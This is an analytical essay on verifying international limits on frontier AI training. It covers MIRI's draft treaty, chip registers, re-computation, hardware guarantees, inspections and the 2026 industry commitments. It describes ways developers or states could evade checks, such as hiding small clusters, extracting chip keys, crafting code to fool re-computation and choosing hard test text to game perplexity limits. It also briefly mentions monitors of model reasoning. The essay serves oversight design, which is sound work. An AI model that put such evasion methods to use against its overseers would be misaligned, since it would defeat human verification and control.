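The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, has written a draft treaty with unusually specific verification terms. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the United States and China would lead a coalition whose technical body would carry out inspections. The draft bans training runs above $10^{24}$ operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took, and requires permission for runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$. MIRI describes these numbers as guesses.

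A developer that wants permission for a training run must first show the technical body its code, its training data and an estimate of the number of operations the run will take. American and Chinese inspectors at the site check that the code uses only approved techniques, and both must agree in writing before the run starts. During the run, the technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause.

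The check on a declared run comes before any violation. A developer that meant to break the limit would probably not declare the run, so most of the other terms are about finding undeclared runs.

### Finding the chips

Training at this scale takes specialised chips that few companies can make, so most proposals begin by counting the chips. Under MIRI's draft, each country has 120 days to bring every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared facilities. The H100 is a common AI chip made by NVIDIA, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The country submits a register of the chips' types, numbers and locations, with serial numbers where it has them. It updates the register at least every 90 days and gives 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors compare the register with their own count at the facilities and with manufacturers' sales records. If everything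 matches, they can conclude that the declared chips were in the declared places on the day of the count.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would add security cameras to check that chips don't leave between inspections. Servers around the world could also locate chips by sending them signals and timing the replies, since the time a reply takes limits how far away the chip can be. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key, but anyone who extracted the key could make the chip seem to be somewhere else.

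Satellites can search for undeclared data centres by recording large buildings, electrical substations, transmission lines and waste heat. One H100 chip draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling. MIRI thinks intelligence services can probably locate sites with as few as 10,000 H100s. But aluminium smelters also use a lot of power, so an image can only raise suspicion, and someone still has to inspect the site to confirm what it is.

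The draft includes a timetable for bringing clusters under monitoring, starting with the largest.

| Cluster size, in H100s or equivalent | Time it needs to reach the $10^{24}$ limit | When the plan has it under monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

For clusters of 1,000 chips or fewer, the deadline is about as long as the cluster would need to break the limit. Nuclear inspectors apply the same principle when they match their visits to conversion times. But these are targets for the first search, and the 90-day updates that follow are much slower. A country that secretly assembled 1,000 chips the day after an update could complete seven forbidden runs before the next one. (A run just above the limit would not amount to a breakout, so the response window is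 probably a good deal longer than these times.)

### Seeing what the chips do

The simplest way to control how a country uses its chips is to keep inspectors and tamper-proof cameras in the buildings that house the chips, and to switch off any chips whose use the inspectors can't check. The draft provides for both.

If the chips stay on, instruments can measure their power use, heat and network traffic. If the readings match what inspectors would expect from permitted work, they can conclude that the cluster was probably running existing models instead of training a new one. Scher and Thiergart doubt that such readings would be enough against a state that wanted to disguise its work. They are more hopeful about limiting network traffic, because chips that train a model together have to exchange far more data than chips that answer users' questions. Inspectors could divide a data centre into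 groups of, say, 128 chips and allow only a little data to pass between groups, enough for text but not for training. They would have to check the cables but would not need to see any code. A more intrusive option is a *network tap*, a device that copies the data passing between chips so that a trusted computer can check it for anything that does not fit the declared work.

Partial re-computation tests the declared work directly by repeating some of it. The developer provides its code, its data and copies of the model saved at intervals during training. The verifier picks some intervals at random, repeats the computation from the copy saved at the start of each, and checks whether the result matches the next copy. If it does, the verifier can conclude that the developer did that work and count the chip-hours it took. The verifier then subtracts all the verified chip-hours from those the site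 had available to find how many remain unexplained. Spotting code and data designed to fool this test is one of the open research problems that Baker and colleagues list.

The share of chip-hours left unexplained has to be very small. By MIRI's figures, a run of $10^{24}$ operations takes about 278,000 chip-hours. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so a forbidden run would fit within an unexplained 4%. At a site with 100,000 chips, it would fit within 0.4%. Baker and colleagues warn that methods based on sampling and approximation may miss small violations, and their own methods are meant to detect violations that use thousands of chips for several months. Even 2,000 chips working for three months would do more than 15 times as much computation as MIRI's limit allows.

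*Hardware-enabled guarantees* build the check into the equipment. In the version that Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss in *Part III* of a series on the subject, each AI chip sits with a secure processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor can record what the chip does, sign a statement that the chip followed the rules, and block work that breaks them.

Most of the other methods give evidence about past activity. A processor that blocks forbidden work would give B and C a reason to believe that A's declared chips are complying now. That reason is only as strong as the last check that the devices were intact, and it does not apply to chips without one.

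### People who know

A secret training run needs engineers, technicians and suppliers, any of whom might report it. The technical body or a government can compare a whistleblower's report with other evidence and, if the evidence supports it, conclude that a violation occurred or at least that a site is worth inspecting. Interviews with staff may reveal inconsistencies that lead to the same conclusion. Baker and colleagues consider such programmes simple and ready to use, but their effect uncertain, because it depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

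Suppose each participant independently has a 1% chance of reporting a secret run within a year. With 200 participants, the chance that somebody reports it is 87%, but with ten it is only 10%. Silence is therefore weak evidence of compliance, especially if a violation would require few people. To make reports more likely, MIRI's draft would cancel any contract that forbids them and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

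Intelligence agencies can use intercepted messages, hacking and informants as well as satellites. Under the draft, the United States and China each run their own verification effort, and all members promise not to hide evidence from one another's satellites and sensors. An agency may be able to tell its own government with some confidence that a rival is building a secret site, but other governments will find that conclusion hard to check.

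### From a suspicion to an inspection

If B suspects A of a violation, MIRI's draft gives A 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If B is not satisfied, it can ask for a *challenge inspection* of the suspected site. Once the coalition's Executive Council calls for one, A has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. During that time, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. No country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year, and both the inspected country and the country that requested the inspection must approve the inspectors.

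The whole procedure could take less than a week, but the draft sets no deadline for the Council's decision. A more serious weakness is that the Council's two initial members, the United States and China, can each veto an inspection of their own territory, because the Council decides by consensus. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of that treaty's council vote to stop it.

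The other side could still learn something from a veto. Baker and colleagues suggest that verifiers could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. Both governments would also know of the veto at once, whereas only one of them may have seen the evidence that led to the request. But a country might also use its veto to protect a military secret at the site that has nothing to do with a violation.

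### Detection lags

These proposals include far more information about what each method could reveal than about how soon it could do so. The figures in the table come from MIRI's draft. The last column is a judgement based on what publication would expose.

| Method and the fact it establishes | Detection lag | Who sees the evidence | Can the finding be public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register and chip counts: the declared chips were in the declared places | Not stated (updates at least every 90 days) | The technical body, the United States and China | Yes, if it leaves out exact locations |
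| Remote sensing: a site looks like a large data centre | Days or weeks to locate large sites | Whoever takes or buys the images | Often, because companies sell such images |
| Challenge inspection: what was at a suspected site | Not stated (access within 24 hours of the Council's call) | The inspectors, who tell the Council what bears on the agreement | Probably, as a verdict |
| Power and network monitoring: the declared chips probably did permitted work | Not stated | Whoever runs the instruments | Yes, as a verdict |
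| Partial re-computation: the declared work took place | Not stated | Ideally only a sealed computer | Yes, as a verdict |
| Hardware-enabled guarantees: chips with intact devices followed the rules | Not stated | The device, which can release a signed result | Yes, as a verdict |
| Whistleblowers: an insider reports a violation | Not stated | The technical body or government that receives the report | Only if it does not identify the insider |
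| National intelligence: signs of a hidden site or run | Not stated | The agency and those it chooses to tell | Often not |

The figures cover how fast inspectors and governments must act once they know where to look, but not how long it takes before anyone becomes suspicious. In Gan's example, neither country would pay for more than about one finding every 18 months on average. Without an estimate of how long a hidden run would go unnoticed, nobody can say whether these methods would achieve even that rate.

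### Building the system first

The time it takes to set up a verification method and the time it then takes to detect a violation have to be considered separately. A device that takes three years to develop might report a violation within an hour, while inspectors who could start tomorrow might take months to notice one.

Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could begin immediately. They estimate that engineers could design and test one version of hardware-enabled guarantees in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. The vast majority of the methods they review would need years of research first. Baker and colleagues expect that whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work could offer some assurance with relatively little preparation. They think states could probably get around checks built into or attached to chips until researchers make substantial progress,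 and that owners may have to replace chips that are not secure enough.

In 2024, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers estimated that it would take two to five years to develop on-chip mechanisms secure against a capable state that feared the consequences of being caught, and only months to develop less secure ones. MIRI cites this estimate and hopes that fitting the mechanisms to existing chips would take another one to two years, provided that the authorities had already located the chips. The more secure mechanisms would therefore take three to seven years in total. The pause in Gan's example lasts only three years, so unless this work began well beforehand, the parties would have to rely on inspectors for the entire pause.

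### What remains hard to see

MIRI expects clusters of 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, is unsure about clusters of 1,000, and thinks those below 100 may be quite difficult. Small clusters become more useful as developers learn to train one model across many sites. MIRI also thinks smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Inspectors could confirm every entry in China's register without learning where those chips are.

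As algorithms improve, smaller and smaller sites become worth hiding. In the conference version of the proposal, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues note that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that takes a 100-chip cluster 117 days to train today would take the same cluster 13 days two years from now. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was by itself worth about two years of ordinary progress.

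The draft therefore also restricts algorithmic research, which is even harder to verify. A few people with ordinary computers may be able to develop a new approach, and satellites would not detect their work. MIRI proposes that American and Chinese officials interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. It estimates that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, so it may be possible to keep track of many of them. Inspectors might also notice an unfamiliar technique in a declared run, but a developer could keep a secret discovery out of any run that inspectors would see.

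Existing models could also do forbidden research. MIRI considers it much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than to verify that nobody is using an existing one for such research, and the difference will matter more as models get better at research.

A careful finding would therefore be that the chips A declared stayed within the limit through 30 April. Even if this becomes common knowledge, B and C may disagree about whether A has undeclared chips.

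### When evidence is dangerous

The parties may not want inspectors to publish what they find. Checking a training run can involve a developer's code, data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a rival that obtained the weights could run the model without paying to train it. A detail from inside a secret project may identify the person who reported it or reveal how an intelligence agency intercepted a message. Agencies also commonly share intelligence on the condition that the recipient asks permission before passing it on.

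MIRI's draft agreement gives the United States and China access to everything the technical body learns, but does not guarantee the other members the same access. When the technical body tests new models, the details of the results stay secret by default, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). Other members might therefore have to rely on what the United States and China tell them.

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that a conflict between transparency and security is the main reason why states so seldom limit their weapons by agreement. Arming is expensive, so rivals could both gain by agreeing to arm less. To trust such an agreement, each needs to see enough of the other's forces to be sure that it is complying. But what it sees may also help it to attack, for example by revealing where those forces are or how weak they are.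 Let $t_v$ be the least transparency that is enough to verify compliance, and $t_s$ the most that a state can allow without endangering itself. An agreement is possible only if

$$t_v \le t_s$$

and Coe and Vaynman think that this condition often fails. Their cases are Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War of 1991, the arms competition between the world wars and the Cold War.

The same conflict arises in MIRI's draft. It concentrates chips in declared facilities, partly so that other countries can disable them if necessary, and it permits sabotage and military strikes as a last resort. The register would therefore also serve as a list of targets. MIRI regards this vulnerability as a deterrent to breakout, but a country that feared an attack on a false pretext would see it as a reason not to join. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other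 where their nuclear bases were, and suggest that deterrence and physical shielding could protect data centres. But both countries also kept the positions of their missile submarines at sea secret, so the comparison is only partly reassuring.

### A yes or no that everyone can trust

Engineers can probably do more to protect the secrets inside the chips. Baker and colleagues describe a small computing cluster that both sides have secured, so that a lot of data can enter but very little can leave. A's code, data and model go in with a test that the parties have approved. The cluster runs the test and releases only "pass" or "fail". *Confidential Computing*, a feature of some existing chips, is meant to do something similar by giving only an approved program access to encrypted data. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit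 OpenMined. However, Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break current versions.

A pass-or-fail answer reveals at most one bit of information, so a monthly verdict would reveal at most 12 bits a year about a model that may take up trillions of bits. The developer's secrets are less protected if the verifier can keep asking new questions, because a thousand answers can reveal a thousand bits. If the developer could see the questions in advance, it could object to intrusive ones, but it could also prepare a model that passes the test while breaking the rules.

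For a verdict to become common knowledge, A, B and C must all trust it, and each must know that the others do. If B built the cluster, C may suspect that B can make it print "pass" for a friend. Even if C doesn't suspect this, A may not know that. The parties therefore need to agree beforehand on the test and its error rate. They also need evidence that the model A submitted is the one it trained or uses. The result should carry a date and a signature that nobody can forge, and reach all of them together.

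They also need equipment that none of them could have rigged. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival countries could design it jointly and justify every choice to one another, which would make it hard to hide a weakness in it. If they can't cooperate that closely, each bloc could supply its own processor, and the device would lock unless both processors gave the same answer. Each bloc would then have to trust only its own processor, and a country outside both could trust the device as long as it thought the blocs were not colluding. The blocs would still need a shared enclosure to protect the part that compares the answers, perhaps built in layers by different blocs. If the processors gave different answers, everyone would learn that something was wrong, but not who was to blame.

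Devices with a sound design can still be compromised during manufacturing. Aarne and Petrie propose that representatives of each bloc watch production and that laboratories take apart a random sample of finished devices. Sampling one device in a thousand gives a 63% chance of picking at least one compromised device if there are 1,000 of them, but only a 1% chance if there are ten. Ten compromised devices could not hide a large training run, though a single one might be enough to smuggle out a model.

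## What the public commitments of 2026 established

AI developers made several public commitments in 2026, but none of them limits training runs as the agreement of 1 March does for A, B and C. Some were requests or proposals, others promised audits, and the two companies that reported slowing down did so on their own. The table compares the main ones. (*Embedded evaluators* are outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees.)

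| Statement | Public to all parties? | One text? | Conditional on others? | Who checks? | First finding, as of 3 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement, July | Published online | Yes | It promises nothing | Nobody | None |
| Pledges on embedded evaluators, September | Published online | No | No | The evaluators | In November, about Anthropic |
| White House Accord, 29 September | Signed together | Yes | No | Each company's own auditor and board | None (auditors due by 31 December) |
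| OpenAI's proposed limits, 22 and 30 November | Published online | Only OpenAI's | Yes, they need a common standard | Not settled | None |
| Anthropic's delay and waiting period, 30 November | Published online | Only Anthropic's | No | Mainly Anthropic | None |

Most of these statements came from the heads of leading companies, and the press covered them. Each developer could therefore be nearly certain that the others had read them, and that the others were nearly certain of the same. A web page is not quite a public event, because a rival might not have read it, but it was at least common p-belief, for a p close to 1, that each developer had made its statements.

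### A request from employees

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google's vice president for AI safety. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI and Anthropic also backed it as companies.

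John Schulman, now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, was largely right that the statement helps create common knowledge. Before July, a scientist at OpenAI might have heard privately that colleagues at Google were worried, without knowing whether Google's leaders had heard the same about OpenAI. The statement put their names under one public text, and everyone knew that the others could read it too.

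The statement made a fairly modest view common knowledge. Its signatories said that industry, governments and society "may need the option to buy time". People can sign that whether they want to slow down now or only want slowing down to be possible. Leo Gao of OpenAI wants to slow down now, and in a personal comment he called for coordination to slow the race because nobody is willing to stop alone. The statement contains no promises that a signatory could break or an inspector could verify.

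Schulman also wanted the labs to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. In September, some of them began to.

### What "pacing" means to different companies

On 12 September, Amodei published his first essay on pacing. Anthropic committed to the first of the essay's three steps, embedded evaluators, without waiting for anyone else. He recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the other two steps would involve governments, and that the United States would keep its export controls while seeking coordination with China on safety.

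Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly agreed with Amodei about pacing and supported letting outside evaluators check how safe the models are. He soon clarified that pacing does not mean stopping, but does mean accepting slower progress than would be possible, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. OpenAI now writes a *safety case*, an explicit argument that a run is safe, before any reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, also welcomed "deliberate pacing".

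So it became common knowledge that several leaders endorsed pacing. But they did not endorse the same text, and they understood "pacing" differently, much as B and C did when they read the training limit in two languages. Amodei wanted governments to help set the pace. Altman thought the labs should first do what they could on their own, and that they would most clearly need official support for international coordination.

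Even the part they agree on, going slower than possible, is hard to check. Almost any speed could fit that promise, since only the company knows how fast it could have gone. If Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models every month, each could still say it was holding back.

The pledges on embedded evaluators are more definite, because outsiders can at least find out whether the evaluators have arrived. In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, assess its models and safety practices. In November, METR published its finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. An outside finding was public about two months after the pledge, which is quick compared with the other commitments of 2026.

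The finding was about how fast a developer was progressing, and such news can weaken restraint. A rival that had been unsure whether Anthropic was pulling ahead now had a reason to worry, and could tell that other rivals had read the same report. In an assurance game, that might make each rival more likely to advance.

The evaluators may also see less than the pledges suggest. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, praises Anthropic and OpenAI for the commitment but says that neither has given evaluators the full access of an employee, partly to protect intellectual property. Trade secrets here create the same conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe for missile sites. If a company decides which systems its evaluators may access, a clean report covers only those systems.

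### What the six companies signed at the White House

The accord of 29 September most resembles the ceremony of 1 March. Executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia met at the White House and signed a one-page document together with President Trump. Each could see the others sign, so it is common knowledge among them that all six made the promise. Microsoft, whose chief executive had just welcomed pacing, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

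The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text. Each company has to adopt four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment. The controls must also ensure that models don't hack into other systems or access them in unintended ways.
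2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same things independently.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the other three.

The companies' duties do not depend on one another, so the companies can't all end up waiting for someone else to go first, as developers with conditional pledges can. But the accord is about safety controls, and a company could comply fully while training ever larger models as fast as it could. B therefore could not learn whether A is holding back from even a perfect audit under the accord.

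*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is also voluntary. The signatories said lawmakers might later turn it into law. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, calls it a light approach, which Trump described as "self-policing".

The accord leaves each company to choose its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it names no common auditor or testing method, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to work out standards. Until they do, passing one company's audit may mean something different from passing another's. Alaga and Schuett's version, in which a single auditor serves every company, would avoid this. The accord also sends the auditor's reports to a committee of the company's own board. If the board keeps them private, rivals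 will know no more about the company than before.

On 3 December, the White House set dates for some of these steps after officials met the companies, according to CNA. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet and review its compliance.

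The auditor is due 93 days after the signing, and the minimum standards are due a month later. An auditor hired on the last permitted day might have no minimum standards to check against during January. The board could also hold its review before any audit was complete. Unless the companies act before these deadlines, an audit against the new standards is unlikely to be finished before February, more than four months after the signing.

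These dates are deadlines for setting up the system and do not specify the detection lag. If A, B and C used the same auditors and timetable for a limit on training runs, a violation on the day after the signing would go unreported for at least three months. In the repeated game with a 10% monthly chance that the contest ends, the agreement can hold with a lag of at most three months if advancing alone is worth 6.

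The public dates make it easier to tell when a company is late. A company can announce that it has hired an auditor, so if one of the six has announced nothing by early January, the other five will have reason to ask why. Before 3 December, they could not have told a late company from one that still had time.

### A common limit measured in perplexity

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit on capability itself. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argues that developers should compare their models by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers usually work with its logarithm. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words), this is

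$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

where P is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower L means better predictions.

GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test text, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. A recent model that began producing major results in mathematics scored about 0.76. If these scores are based on natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, and the recent model 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities to appear at a score between 0.70 and 0.68, which corresponds to a probability of about 50%, but he does not know what they will be.

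He proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross them until they can monitor their models well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

This has some advantages over a limit on computation like the one in MIRI's draft treaty. A developer can measure L during a run and stop before it crosses the limit. The limit also wouldn't need to come down each time somebody found a way to train an equally good model with fewer chips. A METR employee quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* prefers perplexity to computation for much the same reason.

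Each developer measures L on its own text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's test because its figures come from its internal code. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief has said the labs' scores are not directly comparable. If the limit were 0.70 and A reported 0.72, B could not tell how A's model would score on B's text. A developer that wanted to keep training would also have a reason to choose text that was hard to predict, because that would make its model look less capable.

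Perplexity also misses a great deal of progress. Pachocki acknowledges that teaching a model to reason step by step makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity. As thezvi points out, OpenAI's scores hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 could do much more. If developers had agreed in 2023 on a limit slightly beyond GPT-4, all of them could have made that progress without exceeding the limit. A usable limit would need tests besides perplexity, and Pachocki's wording allows for them.

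Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence, though the limits could rise as safety methods improve. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards to pass each threshold. At the first, it would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model.

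They also described the problem that B has with A. They wrote that OpenAI makes important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". As an example, they cited OpenAI's pause in September of the training and evaluation of its most capable models. They said the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it could not tell what its rivals were doing.

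A shared limit might solve this. The two November texts made public that OpenAI wants one and roughly how it would measure it, but OpenAI has not yet proposed a limit that anybody could sign. Pachocki gave no first limit and no date, according to PYMNTS. Altman and Brockman did not settle who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that exceeded the limit, Diario TI reports.

Altman has linked the idea to the standards that the accord's signatories agreed to develop together, and Amodei has welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure. They disagree about who should set the limit. OpenAI would rely on shared standards among the labs, while Amodei wants a law that would let public agencies or licensed third parties block training or deployment.

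### A pause that outsiders cannot see

Also on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. The delay of at least six weeks would give the company time to improve its security and the model's alignment. He said that no security incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would wait longer if it was still not satisfied in January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes his view that six weeks is "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

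Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment, and wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. The wait delays research by much less than 14 days, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. Suppose a new model makes research 25% faster than its predecessor did (an invented figure). In 14 days with the old model, researchers do what would have taken 11.2 days with the new one, so they lose 2.8 days. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, they would lose 12 to 18 days.

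*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. Anthropic alone also decides when it is satisfied. Meanwhile it kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November. The blogger raises a similar doubt about the 14-day rule, which exempts safety work, because Anthropic decides what counts as safety work and what counts as capabilities research.

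Anthropic had already disclosed, in the prospectus it filed on 26 October for its stock market listing, that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect its model weights from theft. The filing is better evidence than the essay because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. For that reason, even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic delayed something. But the filing gives neither the old start date nor the new one, and it describes a decision that Anthropic had made by late October, so B could not use it to find out whether Anthropic was training the model in December.

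An embedded evaluator could fill some of this gap. In January, an evaluator with access to Anthropic's planning documents and computing logs could publish a dated statement that the company had planned to start in November, and that no pretraining run for the next model began before a certain day. The statement would reveal almost nothing about the model, and it could make that part of the delay common knowledge among everyone who trusted the evaluator. The evaluator could also use the logs to check whether anyone had used a new model for forbidden research during its 14 days, but would have to judge which projects were really about safety.

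Even an evaluator with full access could not determine whether Anthropic would have met its November date without the delay, because schedules also slip for technical reasons. Moving the start date to stop thieves from copying its weights was also partly in Anthropic's own interest, so rivals can't conclude much about whether it would hold back for their sake. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

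The delay does avoid one weakness of Anthropic's June offer, which Tech Trenches describes as a pledge that never has to be kept because some rival will always refuse. This time Anthropic acted without waiting for its rivals. OpenAI did the same when it paused in September, and outsiders have as much difficulty checking its account as Anthropic's.

### What competitors may tell one another

Antitrust law makes it risky for the developers to send each other their training schedules, though that would be simpler. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts normally condemn an agreement to limit output without asking whether the parties had a good reason. A deal between rivals to delay their next models could look much like such an agreement. European law also covers "concerted practices", in which competitors coordinate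 without reaching a formal agreement.

Good intentions may not be enough to make an agreement among competitors lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a rule that stopped engineers from bidding against one another on price. The engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected this defence.

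Swapping information can be illegal even without a deal, and courts can treat it as evidence of a secret one. The risk is greatest with recent, detailed information about a company's plans, which is what B wants to know about A. Until 2023, American antitrust agencies had a "safety zone" for surveys of prices and wages in health care, which other industries used as a guide. A third party had to run the survey, the data had to be more than three months old, at least five providers had to take part, and the results could not reveal any individual provider's figures. Developers who followed such rules would learn from an average, after more than three months, that one of them had probably broken the limit, but not which one.

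American law generally protects competitors who petition the government together, which makes a request like the employees' statement safer. A company can also usually announce its own plans publicly. But a public offer to hold back if rivals do the same is riskier, because the Federal Trade Commission has treated some such offers as invitations to collude. An unconditional delay is therefore legally safer than a conditional one.

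Altman said in July that a mechanism for slowing down must not look like collusion between the leading labs, according to Inc. Russia. In September, he said that OpenAI did not need an antitrust exemption to start giving the public more confidence, and mentioned independent auditors, The Free Press Journal reports. These positions are consistent because OpenAI can hire an auditor and publish the results without agreeing on anything with Google, but it could not safely agree with Google on a maximum size for their models.

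The president's signature on the accord probably doesn't change this. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved of their scheme to raise prices. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity unless a statute authorised the approval. Companies that want a common limit on training would therefore be much safer if Congress or a regulator acting under a statute imposed it, which is another argument for the legislation that Amodei wants.

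### The United States and China

A law passed in Washington would not bind Chinese developers. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei welcomed the White House's steps to set up an incident reporting hotline with China and encourage further cooperation. According to Axios and Reuters, the two governments also agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due by November. The American side calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese statement uses the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

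A hotline lets each government decide what to report and gives the other no inspectors, chip counts or other way to verify it. American officials would also have trouble vouching for their own developers, since the accord's audit reports go to company boards.

The hotline could still help an agreement that had another means of verification. In Gan's example, a 14-day delay in passing on a finding made cooperation end almost two months earlier, and a direct line with dated messages could remove most of that delay. Without another means of verification, neither government can learn much from silence on the line, because the other side may have had no incidents or may have decided not to call.
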